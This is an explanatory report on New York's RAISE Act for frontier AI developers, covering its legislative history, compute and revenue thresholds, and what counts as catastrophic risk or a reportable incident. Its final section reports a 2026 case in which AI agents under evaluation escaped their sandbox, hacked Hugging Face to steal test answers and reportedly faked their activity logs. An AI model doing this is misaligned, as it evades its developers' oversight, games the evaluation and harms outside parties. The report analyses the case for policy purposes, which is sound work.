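# New York's RAISE Act: what frontier AI developers must do from January 2027, and how the Attorney General's ASSET unit will enforce it

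## How New York's frontier AI law reached its final form

New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models. From January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect, these companies must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with the highest revenues must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register with the state and pay towards the cost of oversight. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the act, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The two versions differ so much that readers need to know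 which one a description refers to.

### Compute, weights and civil actions

A frontier model consists largely of model weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on data, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's controls, which is why AI legislation so often addresses the theft of weights.

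Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. New York's law applies when training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to do that many.

Legislators favor this measure because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and computing on this scale is so expensive that the threshold excludes nearly all start-ups and university laboratories. They are particularly worried about dangerous capabilities. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes's office cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, because a developer can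 train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and pass on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

A civil action is a lawsuit that seeks money or a court order rather than a criminal conviction. Under the RAISE Act, the state sues and asks a court to make a company pay a penalty. The state ordinarily has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

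### From the first drafts to the June 2025 vote

Bores holds a master's degree in machine learning and worked for several years at the data-analysis company Palantir. He told Transformer in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that the bill grew out of the safety commitments AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. He thought the companies were not keeping those commitments, because they were skipping proper checks and releasing models without public safety documents. He argued that a company chasing a quarterly target or its next round of funding has a strong reason to take shortcuts on safety, and that a legal minimum binding every competitor weakens it.

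In a memo accompanying the bill, Bores listed four things AI laboratories should do: have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. An earlier New York State Senate draft addressed the second and third by requiring a yearly independent audit and barring retaliation against employees who reported dangers, but the legislature passed a version without either provision. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores said the retaliation ban was dropped because New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct.

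Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025. In New York, a bill reaches the governor only when she asks for it. Hochul did not ask until December, which left six months for lobbying.

### The fight over the governor's signature

The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress urged a veto, and Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked any "demonstrated urgency." Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes an industry association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, which objected that the required safety protocol would add "layers of busy work" with no clear standard for a satisfactory one. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other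 New York bills. Some of the ads warned of lost jobs and harm to start-ups, though few start-ups could have afforded to train a model the bill covered.

Labor groups, some investors and start-ups, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it.

On September 29, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject, which gave opponents of the RAISE Act an alternative to recommend. Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, argued that matching California would in effect create a national standard while Congress failed to act. The New York sponsors regarded California's law as a minimum to build on. An unnamed source quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* feared that if New York copied it, that minimum would "suddenly become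 the ceiling."

Hochul initially took the industry's side of that argument. In the second week of December she sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with language almost identical to California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators received it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that people close to the talks thought a veto likely. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for the governor. The fundraisers show access but don't establish why she chose the California text. Her stated reason, in her signing memo, was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity."

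The two sides settled by December 19 through a chapter amendment, a device peculiar to New York. The governor signs a bill as the legislature passed it, and in return the legislature passes a second bill with the agreed changes. The sponsors accepted the California text as a base but won several concessions. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed from California's law. A reasonable belief that an incident had happened would be enough to require a report. Developers' safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, where the governor's draft had asked only how they "approach" it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists these gains along with a new state office that has wider powers than its California counterpart.

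After the fight over the bill, Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the deal. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the two states' laws a "starting point." Leading the Future, an industry-financed political fund, had meanwhile announced that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress.

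The chapter amendment took another three months to become law. Bores and Gounardes introduced it in January 2026 as bills A9449 and S8828. The second chamber passed it on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The June 2025 text and the final text

The amendment repealed the entire article the legislature had passed and replaced it with a new one. Comparing the June version, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), with its replacement, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), shows the main differences.

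| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a large company | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Main safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
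| Releasing an unreasonably risky model | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 |

The most important provision removed was the June text's ban on a large developer deploying a frontier model when that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." The wording was objective, so a company could have broken the law while sincerely believing its model safe, though some accounts described the ban as depending on the company's own test results. "Deploy" also included the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction ordering the company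 to stop, but the final article's section on violations provides only for money penalties.

The final text dropped several smaller duties along with the ban. Large developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the Attorney General a nearly unredacted protocol on request. The June text also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute to produce, but the final text has no separate rule for them.

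The final law kept the duty to have a safety plan but weakened it. Under the June version, a protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked, so a court could have found a plan inadequate. The final law instead lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including the danger thresholds the developer sets for itself, and requires the developer to follow what it writes. Hochul's complaint about specificity had some merit, since the June text relied heavily on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate." Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer in October 2025 that much would depend on how the Attorney General read "reasonable." The final text is more specific about topics but sets few requirements for results, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it has much less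 to fear than it would have had under the June version.

The final law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but changed what developers must report. The June text defined a "safety incident" as a known case of critical harm, or any of four lesser events if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm: a model acting on its own without a user's request; the theft, leak or escape of model weights; a critical failure of the developer's controls; or unauthorized use of the model. The final law replaces this with the "critical safety incident," which in most of its forms requires that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has begun to do damage. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the June text would have required a report when the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but the final text does not require one for the theft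 alone.

Press coverage in December focused on the new revenue test, because an AI company can raise billions from investors and train very large models while selling almost nothing. Transformer gave the researcher Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, as a likely example, and City & State pointed to Chinese developers. The law still covers such companies, despite reports that they had dropped out of it entirely. The final text imposes basic publication and incident-reporting duties on every developer above the compute line, whatever its revenue, whereas the June text had bound only large developers.

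Other additions require large companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, keep a registration up to date and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. MultiState notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the New York bill had such a fee. The office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some duties without new legislation. California's law gives the agency in charge no comparable general power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

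Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country." Berman and Oberfield (2025), two lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King, judged in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that it went no further in substance than California's law. The text supports Gounardes on reporting speed, registration and rulemaking. But the sponsors lost on the issue they had fought hardest over, whether the state could forbid a dangerous release.

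The new preamble is consistent with that outcome, since most of its ten findings concern information. The legislature found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide information "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, so disclosure should be mandatory and standardized. It also found that prompt incident reports would let the government notice dangerous capabilities as they emerge. Only two findings address how developers should behave. In one, the legislature expressed concern that advanced systems built without care could pose catastrophic risks. In the last, it stated that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to those risks. The legislature also listed wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, an unusual example for New York that probably came from California.

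### Outdated summaries

Many law-firm summaries from December 2025 to February 2026 still turn up in searches but describe the text that the amendment replaced, and some mix versions of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) combined the June test for large companies with the penalties negotiated in December. It also listed a yearly independent audit that had been removed from the bill before the June vote. The firm later added a note at the top about the coming changes.

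Early commentary on the law can also give an outdated start date. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law would be enforceable 90 days after signature, which was true of the text Hochul had just signed. On a literal count, the 90th day was March 19, 2026, eight days before she signed the amendment that moved the start to January 1, 2027.

Readers can usually recognize an old summary by its vocabulary. The terms "large developer," "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" belong to the June text, as does any mention of reports to the homeland security division. Section numbers are less helpful because both versions are in Article 44-B of the General Business Law. Section 1422, for example, dealt with penalties in June and now deals with reporting.

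Under the final text, developers send their filings to the new office within the Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General brings the lawsuits.

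## Which models and companies the law covers

Training compute determines whether the RAISE Act applies to a company, and revenue determines how many duties the company has. Both tests are in section 1420, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* reproduces the codified text.

### The definitions and the two sets of duties

The law's definitions build on the term "foundation model", which means an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The language model behind a chatbot fits this definition, but a system that only steers cars probably does not, however much compute its training used.

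A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. "Person" includes individuals, non-profits and groups acting together, but not government agencies. A developer that intends to use that much compute comes under the law when it starts the training run, perhaps months before it has anything to release. The definition has no cut-off date, so a company that trained a frontier model in 2025 can qualify on January 1, 2027.

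A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes selling access through a website and posting the weights for download. It does not include use by the company's own staff or giving outside experts access mainly to test or develop the model. A developer that keeps its model in-house therefore does not have to publish a transparency report, but it must still report incidents.

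The table lists the duties in the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk of an AI-related disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
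| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Explain any redactions and keep the full text for five years | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
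| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state internal-use summaries, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay the oversight fee | No | Yes |

Section 1422 places the 72-hour reporting duty on every frontier developer, but the Attorney General's civil penalties apply only to large ones. Some published summaries get this division wrong. The law firm Davis Polk describes 72-hour reporting in one passage as a duty of large developers, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats $500 million in revenue as a condition of any coverage.

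### Working out a model's training compute

Engineers usually estimate the compute of a training run with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. For each token, processing the text takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. For models that use only some of their weights for any given token, as many current ones do, the formula counts only the active parameters.

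Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^14), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the law's threshold. Halving both inputs cuts the total to a quarter, so training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes only 3 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

The smaller model may later cross the threshold, because Section 1420 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with that of the original run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that score well. If the developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for this training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer that plans the extra training from the start is a frontier developer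 from the beginning of the first run.

The formula is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts and learning from them take different amounts of compute. A developer near the threshold would do better to calculate its total from hardware use. For example, 50,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second for 60 days perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The law counts all integer and floating-point operations equally, so switching to less precise arithmetic does not lower the total.

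Section 1420's definition does not mention compute used for trial runs or abandoned runs. It counts compute used to train the model itself, which seems to exclude such runs. A researcher told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that AI companies do many trial runs before they commit to a final one.

### Hard cases

A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold but sells nothing has only the lighter duties, though its status can change each January. If its revenue in 2027 is $600 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028.

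The revenue of a lab's parent and sister companies counts toward its own, so a lab that earns $5 million is a large frontier developer if its parent earns $10 billion. An investor's revenue also counts if it controls the lab, but the act does not define control. A majority shareholder would ordinarily have it and a passive investor with a 5% stake would not, but a cloud company that owns a third of a lab and supplies its computers is a harder case. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, discussing California's matching test, suggests that affiliates could include major investors. That would make many well-funded start-ups large frontier developers, though an investor's money alone does not amount to control.

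The law is harder to apply to fine-tuned models. Suppose company A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and releases its weights, and company B fine-tunes the model with another 10^23. B's version appears to be a frontier model, because the original training run counts towards its total. But B is a frontier developer only if B itself "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and it has used less than a thousandth of A's amount. On the most natural reading, the law covers A but not B.

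The same reading leaves a gap. If A used 9 × 10^25 operations and B adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company has used that much compute itself. Companies that planned this together could count as one person, since the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert," but companies that acted independently could not. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide to the same definition in California's law, advises companies to add up cumulative compute for every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified. That is the cautious course until the new state Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) issues a rule.

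A distilled model usually falls outside the law. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of a stronger model's output takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If the stronger model has 200 billion active parameters, generating all that text took roughly another 4 × 10^24. Even if DIGIT counted both, the total would be under 6% of the threshold. Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights, looks different in law because it modifies an existing model, so the original compute probably still counts. Two small models of similar ability could therefore have different legal status because of how their developers made them.

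CSIS links the distillation clause in the June 2025 bill to concern over DeepSeek-R1, a strong and apparently cheap Chinese model released in January 2025. It argues that such a clause would not have covered small, powerful models made by other methods, and suggests that New York's legislators dropped it for that reason.

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. An example is a hospital that pays for access to a chatbot and adds its own software.

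### The New York connection and the exemptions

Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models that are at least partly developed, deployed or running in New York. The company can be based anywhere. A Chinese developer whose model New Yorkers use through a website or app has the same duties as a Californian one if the model is above the compute threshold, though New York may find it harder to collect a penalty from the Chinese developer.

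Perhaps few Chinese developers have reached that threshold. The highest estimate for a Chinese model on a mid-2025 list by the research institute Epoch AI was 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus, although the list is now old. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a developer starting from the GLM-4-Plus level would cross 10^26 in about eight months.

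A model can have the required New York connection without any customers in the state. A model that a company never releases could qualify if engineers in Manhattan help train it or if it runs on servers in Buffalo. A model that a developer trains and uses entirely in Texas would not qualify. Coverage under Section 1425 depends on the model, not on where harm occurs, so a developer whose model operates in New York would apparently have to report a critical safety incident involving that model in Ohio.

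Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A university that sold commercial access to a frontier model could not rely on the exemption for that business, and a university in another state would not be exempt. The section also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a public-private program that gives New York's research institutions shared computing power, and a related institute defined in the Economic Development Law. The act has no general exemption for non-profits or for developers that release their model weights for free.

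### Which developers probably qualify

Outsiders can only estimate which developers exceed the law's training-compute threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two inputs to the usual formula for estimating training compute.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave training compute figures above 10^26 operations for only two models. It put Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26 with fairly high confidence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch was tracking three models above that level: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch's website lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

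The two counts differ on GPT-4.5, which the earlier list placed below the threshold at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch marked that figure as low-precision. When it infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, GPT-4.5 could fall on either side of the threshold.

These counts are far below earlier projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Secrecy explains some of the shortfall, and efficiency may explain some too. On December 5, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, relayed a disclosure by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases "considerably less." An Anthropic researcher had reportedly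 confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement did not rule out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had used more.

A company needs only one model above the compute threshold to count as a frontier developer. The most likely candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* identifies as the five with the most resources. The public evidence that a company has crossed the threshold is strongest for xAI. Epoch's mid-2025 list had no compute estimates for Google's newest models, and Meta's largest entry, the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, was below the threshold at 5.2 × 10^25 operations. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register.

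All five probably have enough revenue to fall in the upper tier. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by late summer 2026, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that register, which will be the first official record of which companies are in that tier.

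### Whether compute and revenue are good tests

The revenue test limits the costlier duties to companies that can afford them, and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. New York took the $500 million figure from California, whose legislators arrived at it partly through bargaining. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that they had raised it from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab that launches its first product in February 2027 and earns $5 billion by December has only the lighter duties all year, even if millions of people use its model.

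Supporters of the compute test value it mainly because it keeps the law narrow. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argued that thresholds help make rules proportionate, but accepted that specific numbers go out of date. Cost also keeps small firms outside the law's scope. Companies above 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to a statement in a California Legislature bill analysis.

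That argument weakens as computing gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a Center for a New American Security projection that the cost of a 10^26-operation run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. New York's final text also lacks the earlier $100 million spending floor, which would have excluded cheaper runs. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. In New York the burden would be light for firms below the revenue line, which need only publish basic facts, report grave incidents and avoid misleading statements.

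The risk of missing dangerous models is more serious. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the RAISE Act, has warned that a test based on compute costs could overlook smaller models with real risks. The group has an interest in weaker regulation, but the evidence supports its warning. Transformer reported that Grok 4, despite its record training run, was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence, because the company said that some models that stayed within 10^26 operations had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". The RAISE Act would not require Anthropic to produce a transparency report for such a model or to cover it in its framework.

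The threshold also leaves out compute used after training, which reasoning models rely on to improve their answers by working through each question at length. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing regime that imposes duties based on this kind of compute, but it still describes training thresholds as a useful first screen for models that need closer attention.

Regulators also have no independent way to check a developer's compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had a technical way to verify that reported compute was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies with audited public accounts.

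A lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models but require many more filings. The European Union presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Maldonado proposes that a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. That would match the rules more closely to the danger, but a developer can plan its compute before training starts and can't measure capabilities until it has a model to test. California reviews its definitions every year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists early, simple determinations of coverage and outside verification among the review's aims.

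New York has no separate review of this kind. DIGIT's annual report, due from January 2028, may recommend changes to the act. DIGIT's rulemaking power does not expressly allow it to change the 10^26 or $500 million figures, so changing either would probably require a new statute.

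## What counts as a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident

Many of the act's duties depend on two definitions in section 1420. Large developers must address catastrophic risk in their safety frameworks and risk assessments, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York took both definitions from California's SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, so officials there have already had to apply the same wording to real events, though New York is free to interpret it differently.

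### Catastrophic risk

The RAISE Act, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a specified size and kind. That work includes storing the model or using it internally, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has access to it.

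The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material," and it sets no minimum probability. In negligence cases, courts generally treat a kind of harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. A developer whose own tests show that its model can help design a pathogen would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a one-in-10,000 chance is material, and that probably depends on how many people might die.

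A model can materially contribute to a catastrophe without being the main cause. Suppose a terrorist group has money, a laboratory and a trained chemist, and a model solves the one problem that has held them up for months. The model has materially contributed to the attack that follows. Translating a supplier's invoice for the group probably wouldn't count as a material contribution if that were all the model did.

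The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property losses do not combine, so an event with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would not qualify. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data counts and stolen trade secrets probably do too. Lost income may not count as property. If an attack closes a port for a week, the wrecked equipment counts, but the sales that businesses missed may not.

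Section 1423 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of equity, meaning shares and other ownership stakes, does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. If an attack destroys $200 million of a bank's data and equipment and the bank's market value then drops by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. Share prices react to fear as well as damage, so without this rule an alarming headline could push a modest incident over the threshold. The exclusion probably wouldn't apply if a model stole $2 billion worth of shares, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves.

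All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

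The weapons item applies even if the model only answers a person's questions, but the item on cyberattacks and crimes applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a gang used a frontier model to wreck a power company's network and approved each step, the attack would apparently fall outside the second item, even if it caused $3 billion in damage. The act does not specify whose oversight matters, and a person who directs a model in an attack is supervising it in the ordinary sense of the word, though someone could argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful."

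The comparison with human crimes is also difficult because murder, extortion and theft generally depend on the offender's state of mind, and the act includes no method for attributing one to a model. A court might avoid the problem by looking only at what the model did.

Some large disasters are not on the list. For example, if hospitals relied on a model that miscalculated drug doses and 60 patients died, the deaths would not be covered because the model would not have helped with a weapon, done anything resembling murder or escaped anyone's control.

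The definition also has three exclusions. One covers risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains similar instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. This exclusion may not help a developer whose model did more than repeat information, such as working out why a particular experiment kept failing. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as lawful military use, but not that of state or foreign governments. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

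### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The 72-hour reporting duty applies to four kinds of event.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Materialization of a catastrophic risk | Harm resulting from it |
| A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

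An incident involving model weights or loss of control counts if it injures even one person, however slightly, but not if it only damages property. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe. The event could be reportable only if there were evidence of deception.

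The Act's wording leaves unclear when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen, and ten people die before doctors contain it. On one reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialized, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) appears to take this reading, since it treats the 50-person and $1 billion figures as the harm this category requires. On the other reading, the risk materializes when the attack begins, and any resulting harm is reportable. The phrase "harm resulting from the materialization" gives the second reading some support, because it describes the harm as a consequence of the materialization. The second reading would also warn the state while it could still act. A rule from DIGIT could settle which reading applies.

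Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, but it must meet several conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer, not just a customer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, so researchers do not have to file a report each time such a test succeeds. The model must also do it in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The act does not give a baseline for the increase, so a developer would presumably compare the event with its own earlier assessment of the model.

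Summaries of these laws often omit deception. The California State Assembly's hearing paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that relied on that description would miss deception, the category most likely to apply to recent events.

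### Stolen weights and small harms

A theft of model weights that injures nobody is not reportable as a weights incident. It is not a catastrophe either, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because the definition requires the model itself to do one of the listed things, and here people stole the weights. The developer has arguably lost control of the model, but loss of control is also reportable only if it causes an injury.

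If the thieves use their copy six months later to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient dies, the theft has resulted in a death. The developer must then report the theft once it has enough facts to connect the attack with its stolen model. It may never get those facts, since the thieves run the copy on their own machines. Even if it does, the state hears about the theft after the best time to warn likely targets has passed. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

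The single-incident rule matters most when a model causes many small harms. For example, scams run with a model might take $4,000 from each of 300,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. If one AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) ran the scams unsupervised in a single campaign, the state could argue that they were one incident, just as a computer worm that spreads to thousands of companies is one incident. If hundreds of unconnected fraudsters used the same model over a year, the losses would come from hundreds of incidents, and many of those might fall outside the definition anyway because the fraudsters were supervising the model.

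Injuries are also counted per incident, so if 60 people separately follow a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, no single incident has more than one victim. One injury would be enough to require a report if it resulted from tampering with the weights or a loss of control, but a model that gives bad advice in normal use involves neither. Harm that happens to one user at a time can therefore grow very large without the developer having to report it under this law.

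### Three OpenAI incidents from 2026

OpenAI disclosed three events in 2026 that show how the definitions might apply. Each test below assumes that the RAISE Act was in force at the time and that the models exceeded the compute threshold and had the necessary connection to New York.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated computing environment. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that in July the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. The California State Assembly's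 paper quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

The models had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the catastrophic-risk list. But the attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial damage, so it was not reportable as a weights incident, a loss of control or a catastrophe. Deception is the only remaining category under which it could be reported.

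KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower, covering only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception. Arnold and Llerena also concluded that the exception arguably did not apply.

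They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the information public in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local (2026) reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to get around OpenAI's monitoring, that would meet the deception requirement.

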